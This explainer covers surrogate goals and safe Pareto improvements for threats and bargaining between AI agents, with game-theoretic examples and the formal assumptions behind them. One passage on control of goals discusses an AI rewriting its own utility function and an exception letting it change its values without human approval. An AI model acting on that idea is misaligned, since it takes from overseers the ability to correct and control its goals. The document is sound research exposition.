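# Surrogate goals, safe Pareto improvements and the control of AI goals

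## Threats, surrogate goals and what it means to control an AI's goals

A surrogate goal is an extra, harmless goal that a designer gives an AI agent so that other parties will aim their threats at that goal instead of at what people actually value. The idea comes from research on bargaining between AI systems, which borrows much of its theory from economics and the study of war. It assumes that people and organisations delegate decisions to AI agents, and that some of these agents, or the people behind them, try to coerce others. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The threatener is whoever makes a threat, and the target is the agent under threat.

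*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a small commercial example. A business owner lets an AI agent make some of his decisions. A rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. The agent may give in. If it refuses, the rival may run the advertisements anyway, which hurts the owner's business and costs her $100 without driving him out. Now suppose the owner has told his agent beforehand to care about the rival burning $100 exactly as much as it cares about her spending $100 on the advertisements. She can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to drive him out of the market, but if the agent refuses and she carries it out, he loses nothing.

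Here the original goal is to protect the business, and the surrogate goal is to prevent the burning of money. The threat to run advertisements is the default threat, and the threat to burn money is the surrogate threat. An executed threat is one that the threatener carries out after a refusal. The proposal is meant to remove the damage from executed threats.

### Why a threatener goes through with it

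An executed threat leaves both sides worse off. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, points out that doing harm is itself a loss to the threatener, who may also face retaliation or legal action. In his toy game, if the target gives in, it loses 5 and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener executes the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. Without any threat, both get zero. Both would therefore prefer either capitulation or no threat at all to an executed threat. War raises the same puzzle for scholars of international relations, who ask why rational parties would end up with an outcome that all of them like less than an available alternative.

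Part of the answer is that the threatener can misjudge the target's resolve, because it does not know whether the target will give in. With Clifton's numbers, a threat benefits the threatener on average whenever it puts the chance of capitulation above two in seven, or about 29 per cent. If it thinks the chance is one half, the threat is worth 1.5 to it on average, and half of the time the threat ends in the outcome that neither side wanted. A target could deter the threatener by proving that it would refuse. But simply claiming so is weak evidence, because a target that would give in has reason to make the same claim. The political scientist James Fearon gave private information of this kind, together with the incentive to misrepresent it, as one of his explanations of why rational states fight.

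Incompatible commitments are the other main route to an executed threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60 per cent of a contested resource. Neither can immediately verify what the other has done, and both lock in the demand before discovering that the two demands add up to 120 per cent. Each AI could drop its demand on finding that the other has made an incompatible one, but an AI known to back down in this way invites the other to demand a great deal, so each may reason that it should stay firm. Clifton's agenda adds a reason to commit quickly. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver gains by being the first to throw the steering wheel out of the window, provided that the other driver sees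 it.

Clifton's later essay on artificial general intelligence, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, argues that sufficiently capable AI systems might avoid some causes of conflict but not all. Such systems might let a counterpart inspect copies of themselves, or jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. These devices would help with private information and with promises that nobody can otherwise enforce, but they would not eliminate incompatible commitments, since an agent must sometimes commit before it knows what others have committed to. Early systems might also be able to start a destructive conflict some time before they can inspect one another's workings. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* identifies similar causes of conflict between AI and people, where misjudgement is especially likely because an AI's capabilities are hard to measure. These arguments all rely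 on bargaining models, many of them built for states. They show that capable agents can fall into costly conflict, but not how often they would.

### The platinum sphere

Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* gives the best-known illustration of a surrogate goal. Alice wants to make money but cares even more about staying alive, so Bob can demand her money by threatening to kill her. She therefore adds to her goals a strong desire to prevent the existence of a platinum sphere with a diameter of exactly 42.82 cm. If she cares enough about this and Bob knows it, he can threaten to make such a sphere instead. If she refuses and Bob carries out that threat, the sphere exists but Alice is still alive.

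The goal is deliberately arbitrary. Spheres of this size and material rarely occur by chance, so Alice can keep earning money and avoiding death without thinking about platinum. A surrogate goal must also meet several other conditions to work, the most obvious being that Bob must believe that Alice has it.

Clifton's toy game shows who benefits from a surrogate goal. In his version, the principal is separate from the agent that bargains for it, and the surrogate threat is very slightly easier to carry out than the default threat, which gives the threatener a reason to switch.

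| What happens | Principal | Principal's agent | Threatener |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent gives in to either threat | −5 | −5 | 5 |
| Agent refuses; default threat executed | −10 | −10 | −2 |
| Agent refuses; surrogate threat executed | 0 | −10 | −1.9 |

With the surrogate goal in place, a refusal that would have lost the principal 10 loses it nothing, while giving in still loses it 5. Baumann acknowledges that Alice may still hand over her resources when Bob threatens her, because the sphere would be terrible under her new goal, and that a malicious agent may still grow more powerful on what it extorts. The surrogate goal also doesn't make threats rarer. In Clifton's game it makes them slightly more attractive, because a threat becomes worthwhile when the chance of capitulation reaches about 27.5 per cent, rather than about 28.6. The proposal removes the worst outcome,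 but leaves the rest of the extortion problem to other measures.

A surrogate goal is only a partial remedy, but it avoids problems with two alternatives. The first is to build an agent that never gives in to threats. This policy makes threateners worse off, and Baumann worries that they would therefore have reason to punish anyone who adopts it, which would harm the original goal. The second is to pay the threatener off in advance. This avoids the risk of punishment but requires setting a price, and Oesterheld and colleagues note that the right price depends on how the bargaining would otherwise have gone, which nobody knows. A surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off and doesn't require this estimate.

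Baumann doubts that people could adopt surrogate goals themselves, because they cannot easily decide to care about platinum. He mentions possible approximations, such as some people's strong feelings about flag burning, where the flag might stand in for the fortunes of the country, but he calls this comparison debatable. AI systems seem better suited to surrogate goals, because their designers choose, within limits, what they pursue and could include a surrogate goal from the start. AI systems may also have a greater need for one. If a system has learned what humans value and acts to protect it, a threatener with enough power has a motive to harm people to put pressure on the system.

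### Safe Pareto improvements

A surrogate goal is a special case of a safe Pareto improvement, or SPI. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes at least one party better off and none worse off. An SPI is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves each of them at least as well off as before, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes this change as a transformation of the agents' original strategies.

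An SPI is called "safe" because it benefits everyone whatever the outcome would otherwise have been, whereas ordinary proposals for mutual benefit depend on a forecast of that outcome. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates this with the game of Chicken. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is better for both drivers than a crash, but if each expects the other to swerve, neither sees any benefit in the toss. Asking them what they expect doesn't help, because a driver who privately expects to lose does better by professing confidence. An SPI avoids this problem by improving every outcome for both drivers, including the crash, while leaving the strategic situation unchanged. They can therefore agree that it benefits them both even if they disagree about who would have won.

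The surrogate goal fits this pattern if the target is as likely to give in to the surrogate threat as to an equally credible default threat. The threatener then switches to whichever threat it would lose less by carrying out. Threats that are carried out do less damage to both sides, and neither side has more than a negligible reason to change its demands. CLR calls the result an approximate SPI, because losing slightly less when it carries out a threat might tempt the threatener to ask for slightly more.

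Another example is simulated conflict. Two countries dispute a territory worth *d* to each, the first would win a war with probability *p*, and each would lose *c* by fighting. The first country's expected payoff from war is *pd* − *c*. If both countries instead accept the result of a simulation they trust, its expected payoff is *pd*, and the second country also avoids losing *c*. If the simulation is a fallback for failed negotiations, each side can still bargain as hard as it otherwise would. This is a useful comparison for the surrogate goal because neither country has to change its values.

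The guarantee that makes an SPI "safe" only compares the parties' positions before and after the change, for a stated class of original strategies. It doesn't ensure that each party will want to adopt the change. CLR notes that a party might fear that others will bargain more aggressively once they know that failure has become less harmful, or the parties might insist on different SPIs and so have to bargain over which one to adopt.

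### Where the idea came from

The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of work on the subject, *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, traces the proposal to unpublished work Caspar Oesterheld did at the organisation in 2016. Tobias Baumann's 2017 post, the one with the platinum sphere, was the first public account and introduced the name. The post was a runner-up for the AI alignment prize. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently arrived at a similar idea in an article about keeping an AI's design far from outcomes worse than extinction, but he thought it failed because an agent would not keep such a goal.

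Baumann's post is informal, and much of the later work tried to make the idea precise. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021; journal version 2022), Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the term SPI and the first formal model. In this model, principals instruct representatives to play a game for them, and look for instructions that help however the representatives play. The 2024 paper on program games examined when agents would each choose an SPI voluntarily, and developed the kind that works by renegotiating after a failure. Experiments on AI systems followed in 2026, when Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried four ways of getting a language model to respond to surrogate threats as it responds to default ones. That year, Sauerberg and Oesterheld also extended the theory to parties who can pay one another.

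CLR's 2026 research agenda focuses instead on what could stop advanced AIs from using SPIs. It says they would probably use SPIs by default, but that an early system, or a person supervising one, might make a crude commitment that rules SPIs out for good. The agenda includes plans to test whether current models endorse such commitments, do conceptual work on when agents would want an SPI, and prepare to hand some of that work to AI assistants.

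### Control of goals

Most research on AI safety concerns a single system and the people responsible for it. A central concept in this research is intent alignment. An AI is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its overseers want. Such an AI can still make mistakes, and its overseers can want foolish things.

Research on conflict between AIs starts from the observation that intent alignment may not be enough to prevent it. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (2024) describes the setting, in which people delegate to machines that then deal with one another on their behalf. These dealings may still go wrong even if each machine serves its own principal faithfully. The two AIs that lock in demands for 60 per cent could both be perfectly obedient, since their principals might well have approved the demand. *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* concludes that aligning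 the systems does not sufficiently address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure, and that developers cannot safely leave the solution to the systems themselves. Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* argues that such work matters only if intent alignment is either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing conflict.

Surrogate goals belong to this line of research, yet they work by changing one agent's values. In the last row of the table, the threatener carries out the surrogate threat, and the principal loses nothing while the agent behaves as though it had lost 10. The proposal depends on this gap, which is a strange thing to ask for from the standpoint of alignment. Developers ordinarily try to bring an AI's concerns closer to those of its principal, but here they would have to make it care intensely about something its principal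 does not value at all, without disturbing anything else.

Whether they could do it depends on what may be called control of goals, and it helps to break this into five abilities.

- Specifying a goal is the ability to state what the agent should care about, how strongly and in which circumstances. For the business owner this includes saying what counts as burning money, and that burning $100 matters as much as $100 of hostile advertising and no more.

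- Instilling it is the ability to get the specified goal into the system. A designer who could write down a utility function, a formula that assigns a value to each outcome, would only have to add a term. Developers of present-day systems train them, and Clifton's agenda lists as an open problem how an advanced machine-learning agent would come to adopt an appropriate surrogate goal in practice.

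- The goal must also hold in new situations. An agent may respond correctly to every threat its developers thought to try, and then meet a threatener with a different demand, larger stakes or an unfamiliar way of destroying money.

- Proving the goal to others is necessary because threateners act on what they believe about the target. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, observes that people usually infer what an agent values from what it does. An agent that ignores platinum spheres in daily life, as it should, gives an onlooker little reason to think that it cares about them.

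- Keeping the goal over time is a separate matter, since an agent that can change its own values may have reasons to drop the surrogate goal. By caring about platinum, Alice has made herself open to threats about platinum, and she could escape them by ceasing to care.

Familiar alignment work needs most of these abilities too, but surrogate goals require more precision and stronger proof. An assistant that cares a little too much about politeness is still a good assistant, but a surrogate goal that is a little too weak may deflect no threats, because the threatener does better by making the default threat. One that is too strong gives the threatener extra bargaining power. A developer may only need to satisfy itself that its own system is safe, but with a surrogate goal it has to convince an adversary that the AI has that goal.

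People may not have to be the ones who exercise this control. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, argue that an advanced AI might have its own reasons to modify its utility function, such as improving its bargaining position and becoming more resistant to blackmail. Such an AI could adopt a surrogate goal without help. However, its developers have good reasons to forbid it to rewrite its values, and this could prevent it from adopting a useful surrogate goal. In an example from CLR's agenda, developers strictly prohibit their AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war between AIs then kills everyone who could approve. The AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal, however useful one might be. CLR suggests an exception for surrogate goals when consulting humans is impossible. This would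 presumably require an AI that can tell a genuine surrogate goal from other changes of values and that does not abuse the permission.

Surrogate goals therefore seem to require a high degree of control over at least one of the agents involved. If they require all five abilities in full, only developers who have already solved much of the alignment problem will be able to use them, and surrogate goals will be of little use in conflicts involving AIs whose goals nobody managed to control. They could be useful much earlier, and for more kinds of agent, if some of the abilities matter less than they appear to, or if an agent can respond to threats in the right way without a changed goal.

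## What the formal results assume about the agent's goals

The guarantee that an SPI leaves everyone at least as well off comes from a theorem that makes assumptions about what the agents care about. Oesterheld and Conitzer set out these assumptions in a model where two or more principals delegate a decision to representatives, who may be people under contract or software. The principals trust their representatives to play well, but they don't know how they will play and can't put probabilities on the result. They can, however, change the game by forbidding some actions and changing how much each outcome is worth to the representatives. They accept such a change only if, given some weak assumptions about how representatives play, it is certain to leave no principal worse off.

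### The Demand Game

Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert in which geologists have found oil. Each country's parliament appoints a commission, led by Alice and Bob respectively, to decide what to do. A commission can demand the desert or refrain, and it can do either one with the military or with only the country's leader. The four actions are therefore DM (demand with military), RM (refrain with military), DL (demand with leader) and RL (refrain with leader). The two sides fight a devastating war if both choose DM, but not if both choose DL. A country with an army invades one without. The game is symmetric, so the table gives only one country's payoffs. Rows show that country's actions, and columns show the other country's.

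| Own action | Against DM | Against RM | Against DL | Against RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **DM** | −3 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| **RM** | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| **DL** | −5 | −5 | 1 | 2 |
| **RL** | −5 | −5 | 0 | 1 |

Each country does better with an army, whatever the other country does. Against DM, for instance, Aliceland gets −3 or 0 with an army and −5 without one. DM and RM therefore each strictly dominate DL and RL. The remaining choice between DM and RM is a game of Chicken. Each side prefers to demand if the other refrains, but if both demand, they go to war, which is the worst remaining outcome for both. This game has several equilibria, and theorists have no agreed way to choose among them. War therefore remains possible if the parliaments simply tell their commissions to do their best.

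Suppose the parliaments instead forbid both commissions to raise an army and tell them to value a clash of leaders, (DL, DL), at −3, as if it were a war. Such a clash is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions then face this game, in which Alice chooses the row and her payoff comes first.

| | DL | RL |
|---|---|---|
| **DL** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **RL** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each parliament's instruction applies only if the other parliament gives a matching one. Without that condition, Bobbesia could let Bob send the army, and it would gain 5 while unarmed Aliceland lost 5. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such conditional instructions can make any SPI an equilibrium among the principals. The proof requires that each instruction can refer to the others, and that the default gives every principal at least as much as it could secure against opponents trying to harm it.

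### Two assumptions and a proof

Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the changed one, Π(Γ) the outcome the representatives reach when they play Γ, and u the principals' own payoffs. Then Γˢ is an SPI on Γ if, with certainty, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)) for every principal. Both sides use u, so the altered payoffs, written uˢ, matter only through their effect on how the representatives play.

Nobody can predict Π(Γ) or Π(Γˢ), so the argument has to relate the two without predicting either. Oesterheld and Conitzer do this with two assumptions. The first is that representatives never play strictly dominated actions, and that removing such an action from a game does not change how they play the rest. This is standard in game theory, but it becomes implausible if the representatives can make commitments of their own or will meet repeatedly, because a dominated action such as cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma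 may then make sense.

The second assumption concerns isomorphic games, which are the same game with the actions relabelled and each player's payoffs rescaled. Two games are isomorphic if there is a one-to-one relabelling of actions Φ and, for each player *i*, a positive number λᵢ and a constant cᵢ such that

uᵢ(a) = λᵢ · u′ᵢ(Φ(a)) + cᵢ for every outcome a.

The assumption is that representatives play isomorphic games isomorphically, provided that neither game contains dominated actions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), which applies SPIs to promises that others can check afterwards, requires that at least one isomorphism map the outcome of one game to the outcome of the other. The assumption doesn't require this of every isomorphism because some games have several. For example, Rock–Paper–Scissors is isomorphic to itself if rock becomes paper, paper becomes scissors and scissors becomes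 rock. If this isomorphism also had to preserve the outcome, a player who chose rock would have to choose paper as well.

In the Demand Game, the first assumption implies that the commissions play the original game as they would play the smaller game that contains only DM and RM. This smaller game is isomorphic to the changed game, with DL in place of DM and RL in place of RM, and the payoffs need no rescaling. The second assumption then implies that commissions that would have reached (DM, DM) in the original game reach (DL, DL) in the changed game, and likewise for the other outcomes. The remaining step in the proof is to compare the countries' actual payoffs.

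| Outcome by default | Countries' payoffs | Outcome in the changed game | Countries' payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM, DM | −3, −3 | DL, DL | 1, 1 |
| DM, RM | 2, 0 | DL, RL | 2, 0 |
| RM, DM | 0, 2 | RL, DL | 0, 2 |
| RM, RM | 1, 1 | RL, RL | 1, 1 |

Neither country loses in any row, and both gain 4 where there would have been a war. The proof does not use the probability that each commission makes a demand, but the average gain depends on it. In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each demands a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in sixteen, and the change raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

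One objection to the second assumption is that labels matter. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that people often coordinate on whatever option stands out, even where the payoffs give no reason to prefer it. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that any context that affects play belongs in the description of the game, and they leave aside games where such context matters. This exclusion could matter a good deal for AI agents that respond to wording. Such an agent may treat a war and a failed meeting of leaders differently even if its payoffs are the same in both cases.

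### Acting on the assigned payoffs

The formal results assume that the representatives adopt exactly the goals they are given. This is easy to miss because the assumption is in the notation, where Π(Γˢ) is the outcome of play by representatives who pursue uˢ. When the parliaments tell Alice to value a clash of leaders at −3, she values it at exactly −3. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention two ways to arrange this. The parliaments could pay human representatives according to the second table, or use software agents whose goals are fixed by a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that anyone can inspect.

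Payment works only to the extent that Alice cares solely about her fee. If she also cares about Aliceland, she will mind a clash of leaders less than her contract is meant to make her, because she knows the clash does Aliceland no harm. An AI agent that has picked up its principal's real concerns in training could have the same problem. Its general understanding of what the principal wants would conflict with the instruction to treat a harmless event as a disaster.

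In the model, the principals have all five of the abilities that make up control of goals. They specify the goal as a table of numbers, and the representatives adopt it at once. The two assumptions cover every game that the principals might assign, so the representatives never face an unfamiliar situation in which the goal could fail. The instructions are public, so the principals need no further proof of the goal, and binding, so the goal stays in place. This is a reasonable way to study what principals could gain from such control, but the theorem doesn't help those who lack it.

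The Demand Game also changes both representatives, whereas a surrogate goal usually changes one. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore define a unilateral SPI, in which only one principal alters its representative's actions and payoffs. Their example involves two robots that share a resource. Robot 1 can try to steal the resource (T) or refrain (R), and Robot 2 can control access tightly (C) or leave it free (F). Each robot also chooses between projects 1 and 2. By default Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 controls access, so the only hard question left is which project each will choose. Player 1 forbids its robot to steal and assigns it artificial payoffs for the outcomes in which it refrains.

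| Outcome by default | Players' payoffs | Outcome after the change | Players' payoffs | Robot 1's assigned payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1, C1 | 2, 4 | R1, F1 | 3, 5 | 2 |
| T1, C2 | 1, 1 | R1, F2 | 3, 2 | 1 |
| T2, C1 | 1, 1 | R2, F1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| T2, C2 | 4, 2 | R2, F2 | 5, 3 | 4 |

Both players gain in every row. The assigned payoffs are the same as the default ones, although Player 1 really values the new outcomes more highly. Player 1 cannot set Player 2's payoffs, and the argument works only because they happen to rise by the same amount, 1, in every row. Perfect control over one agent's goals is therefore not always enough, since the other side's payoffs must also change in a suitable way.

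In Clifton's toy game, the threatener loses slightly less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the default threat, so the games before and after the change are not quite isomorphic. Even a perfectly instilled surrogate goal of this kind therefore falls slightly outside the theorem. This fits the Center on Long-Term Risk's description of such a goal as an approximate SPI.

### When the payoffs are slightly wrong

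Some mistakes in the assigned payoffs are harmless. Alice can receive ten times as much for every outcome, or a fixed salary on top, and the games remain isomorphic. But the relative sizes of the differences between outcomes must match. In the Demand Game, the difference between yielding the desert and war (0 to −3) is three times the difference between yielding and mutual restraint (0 to 1), and the changed game must preserve this and all other such ratios. For each player, a two-by-two game has two independent ratios to preserve, and a three-by-three game has seven.

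Suppose that Alice ends up valuing the clash of leaders at −2.9. No rescaling turns −3, 0, 1, 2 into −2.9, 0, 1, 2, so the second assumption no longer applies. What follows is an inference from the paper's definitions, not one of its theorems. To show that their two assumptions are consistent, Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine representatives who look up each game in a book. The book has one page for each family of isomorphic games, and each page lists an action for each player. The original Demand Game and the slightly wrong version are on different pages, and the actions listed on one page need not match those on the other. The first page might have Alice demand and Bob refrain, and the second might have the reverse. Aliceland would then get 0 where it would have got 2. Representatives with such a book satisfy both assumptions, so the change is not an SPI, whether the error is 0.1 or 2.

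The natural repair is to assume that representatives play *nearly* isomorphic games alike, but this has to be a claim about likelihoods, namely that a small change in payoffs makes a small change in how often each outcome occurs. If the assumption instead guaranteed the same outcome, the guarantees would chain together. The commissions would reach the same outcome when the loss from war is 3 as when it is 3.1, the same again at 3.2, and eventually the same at 3,000. Few people would believe that a commission demands a desert as readily at 3,000 as at 3. The claim about likelihoods is plausible for many agents, but it needs some model of how they play, and an SPI was supposed to work without one.

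Simple models suggest that a small error can do little damage. In the Demand Game, for example, if Alice's value is −2.9 and both commissions play the equilibrium in which they randomise, Bob demands 25.6 per cent of the time instead of 25. Aliceland's average payoff is then 0.994, compared with 1 without the error and 0.75 by default.

*Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) offers a model closer to extortion. If the target refuses and the threatener goes ahead, the target loses T and the threatener loses C. The threat has credibility α, between 0 and 1, and the two sides settle on the payment R that maximises the product of their gains, (αT − R)(αC + R), which gives R = α(T − C)/2. If the threatener loses less by carrying out the surrogate threat than the default one, the target pays more by α/2 times the difference. The same formula implies that an agent which minds the surrogate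 threat one unit too much overpays by α/2, so the loss grows in proportion to the error. However, the calculation takes the choice of threat as given, and a small shortfall in the surrogate goal could still send the threatener back to the default threat.

The theorem also allows for a different kind of error, because its second assumption requires only that two valuations match, not that either is correct. Suppose Alice takes war too lightly and values it at −2. If she also values the clash of leaders at −2, the two games are still isomorphic, and the change still spares both countries the war. The parliaments therefore only have to make her treat the clash of leaders as she would treat war, which is a narrower task than aligning her in general, though an exacting one.

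### Better than the default, but perhaps not the best

Even if the payoffs are assigned perfectly, it may be unclear why a principal should choose the SPI. Oesterheld has called this a gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's restatement, the theorem compares the SPI with the default strategies, in which the representatives play the original game, but does not show that the SPI beats other kinds of strategies.

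The game with the two robots shows how this can happen. If only Player 1 can commit, it could order its robot to play R2. Player 2's best reply is F2, and Player 1 gets 5, the most that the SPI could ever give it. Player 2 gets 3, less than the 4 it would have had if the robots had settled on (T1, C1) by default, so the order is not an SPI. But Player 1 has no selfish reason to mind. Oesterheld and Conitzer respond that the other player may be unwilling to go along. Many people seem committed, by their sense of fairness, to resist manoeuvres that clearly leave them worse off, and a player who cares about its reputation may want to be known for resisting coercion. Both points are sensible, but they rely on an assumption about the other player that is not part of the theorem.

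An alternative to an SPI can also be better for both sides. In another of their games, the representatives might reach payoffs of (4, 0) half of the time and (0, 4) the other half, for an average of 2 each. An agreement to play a third outcome would give each principal 3 for certain. No SPI can match that, because an SPI must still give at least 4 to the principal who was going to get 4. Principals who agree about the odds should therefore sign the agreement rather than use an SPI, which is meant for principals who do not agree about them.

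The Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda describes two responses to the gap. One is to look for a change that improves on every strategy the agents might start from, so that no rival strategy is left out of the comparison. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* takes this approach with its broader definition, under which an SPI can be any transformation of the agents' strategies. Its main construction is renegotiation after a failure to coordinate, which the agents can also apply to any cleverer strategy someone proposes. The broader definition doesn't involve assigning payoffs to the agents, so this way of closing the gap no longer relies on changing their goals.

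Oesterheld's own suggestion, decision factorization, stays closer to the original proposal. The principal first decides whether to adopt a surrogate goal, and only then considers other commitments. The SPI argument applies fully to that first decision. However, this also makes the case for surrogate goals depend on the order in which principals make their commitments.

### Finding SPIs, and how often they exist

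Principals who want an SPI must also be able to find one. The 2022 paper shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether a game has a non-trivial SPI that follows from the two assumptions, which means that no known method stays fast as games grow. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) treats a more general problem, in which someone must choose which of several games others will play and knows only how the outcomes of some of these games correspond. The chooser may have its own preferences, like an auction designer who wants revenue. If the correspondences can be of any kind, deciding whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single way of playing that fits the assumptions and makes things worse refutes the claim, but ruling out every such exception may take an enormous search. Simple rules of inference, such as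 chaining two correspondences together, can miss valid conclusions. If the assumptions satisfy a technical condition called max-closedness, the rules miss none and give an efficient algorithm for a given set of games. The paper notes that most natural assumptions satisfy this condition, including the two used here. Computation therefore looks like a manageable obstacle, but the algorithm still relies on the payoffs that the agents are assumed to have.

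Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often SPIs exist by generating 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three-by-three to nine-by-nine. Changing the agents' payoffs, as in the Demand Game, produced SPIs much less often than methods that let the players destroy money or pay one another depending on the outcome of a symbolic game. One reason is that changed payoffs generally help only if the original game contains an action that the players would never use. Without such an action, the changed game can only rearrange the existing outcomes, which cannot improve some of them without making others worse. SPIs were between 11.3 and 53.4 per cent more frequent, depending on the method, under a stronger notion of dominance, which rules out more actions as irrational. An advantage of changed payoffs was that the players tended to have less to disagree about when a game offered several SPIs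 of this kind. Random games are a poor guide to how often surrogate goals would be available, because the designer of a surrogate goal deliberately looks for an unused action, such as the threat to make a platinum sphere, which nobody would bother with unless Alice cared about it.

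## Specifying the surrogate goal, and how exact it must be

The theory of SPIs treats the agent's payoffs as a table that the principal can fill in at will. The designer of a real agent has to choose which outcome the agent will dislike, in what circumstances, and how strongly. Baumann sets out requirements for these choices, and some of them are hard to meet together.

### A rare goal or a triggered one

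An agent whose goals have changed is usually less effective at pursuing its old goals, because it spends effort on something else. Non-interference is the requirement that a surrogate goal leave behaviour unchanged when no threat is present. The platinum sphere meets this requirement because it is rare, and Alice could make it rarer by also specifying a certain temperature or a complicated irregular shape.

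Other useful surrogate goals involve more common events. Oesterheld and colleagues chose burning money, which sometimes happens for reasons unrelated to threats. They worry that an agent might waste resources campaigning against art installations in which artists burn banknotes to protest capitalism. An agent with a strong aversion to burning money might save the cash from a house fire before something more valuable.

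The alternative is a triggered goal, which Baumann calls dormant. Alice would then dislike a platinum sphere only if someone made it to carry out a threat. With a trigger, the surrogate goal could even be to prevent something the principal would welcome. For example, an agent could hate donations to its principal's favourite charity, but only those that a threatener makes after a refusal. Carrying out the threat would then do the principal some good. Without the trigger, the agent would obstruct every donation to the charity, and Baumann considers this design brittle even with the trigger.

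A trigger requires the agent to recognise threats, which are hard to distinguish from offers of trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which two people own $10,000 each. One can pay $500 to press a button that destroys all of the other's money, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Both are better off if he sends the money than if she presses the button, just as a buyer and a seller are both better off agreeing on a price than walking away. Payoffs alone therefore don't separate extortion from trade. The article instead compares each with a default option, which might be whatever each party would do if it maximised its own utility. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to leave the other party worse off than the default unless that party hands something over.

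People often disagree about the default. For example, some countries punish those who fail to help in an emergency. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that this is technically extortion of an egoist who would not have helped, though the law can also be seen as a trade that benefits nearly everyone. Alice would face an awkward case if a sculptor said he was about to cast a platinum sphere of 42.82 cm but would stop for a fee. This is a trade if he was going to cast it anyway, but a threat if he only thought of it because of Alice. Another test is to ask how Alice would fare if everyone knew that she refuses such offers, since a reputation for refusing extortion protects her, while a reputation for refusing trade makes her miss good deals. But this test also depends on what other people would have done, which Alice cannot observe.

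The difficulty is smaller if the trigger applies to a narrow subject. A trigger for the platinum goal only has to classify proposals about platinum spheres, which are few, whereas a general threat detector would have to classify every hard negotiation the agent takes part in. A threatener who wants a surrogate threat to work also has good reason to state it plainly.

### Independence and room to escalate

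The surrogate goal should be independent of the original goal, or "orthogonal" to it in Baumann's term. Suppose Alice, who wants to stay alive, chose preventing murder as her surrogate goal. Bob could then threaten both goals by threatening to kill her, so he would have no reason to make a harmless threat instead.

Even if the goals are independent, Bob might threaten both to kill Alice and to make the sphere. Giving the sphere more weight than her life does not rule this out, because Bob may want to make his threat as large as possible. Baumann therefore prefers a surrogate goal without an upper limit, such as one in which a larger sphere is worse, to the yes-or-no goal of preventing one particular sphere. Bob can then increase his threat by choosing a larger sphere, so he has less reason to threaten Alice's life as well.

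If there is a limit to the harm that a threatener could do to the original goal, an unbounded surrogate goal gives it a stronger threat than it had before. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has proposed the opposite change, which is to cut off the utility function at a certain level to reduce the size of threats. The two ideas are compatible if the harm from the surrogate threat grows only as fast as the threatener could have increased the harm to the original goal. For the business owner, the first $100 of hostile advertising may do more damage than the hundredth $100. His agent's aversion to burned money should then level off in the same way, or a rival with a large budget could extort more from the agent by threatening to burn money than she could have by threatening to advertise.

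### Neutrality towards the threatener

Baumann calls a surrogate goal threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive to potential threateners, threatener-hostile if it makes them less attractive, and threatener-neutral if it does neither. A threatener-hostile goal invites the same punishment as a policy of never giving in, while a threatener-friendly goal helps extortionists gain resources. He therefore recommends keeping the goal as close to neutral as possible.

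Whether a goal is neutral depends on facts outside the agent. A platinum sphere 42.82 cm in diameter would weigh about 880 kilograms, so Bob would need tens of millions of dollars' worth of metal to carry out his threat. For many threateners, killing Alice would be cheaper. But death threats are illegal, which makes threatening to create the sphere more attractive. The sphere could become easier to produce if mining advanced, or harder if other users needed all the platinum. The comparison also differs between threateners.

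Carrying out a threat can also provoke retaliation against the threatener. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that a threat against something many people value may lead many of them to punish the threatener. People who disapprove of extortion in general might also retaliate over a platinum sphere, but people who disapprove only of the particular harm would not. The target may retaliate too. In the button example, suppose the man has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of the woman's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500 instead of $500. If he delegates to an agent with a surrogate goal, and the agent retaliates only when someone carries out a default threat, then making the surrogate threat instead would save the woman $2,000, and the change would be far from neutral. To keep it neutral, the agent would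 also have to retaliate after a surrogate threat was carried out, which would destroy $1,000 of the man's money even though the threat itself had not harmed him.

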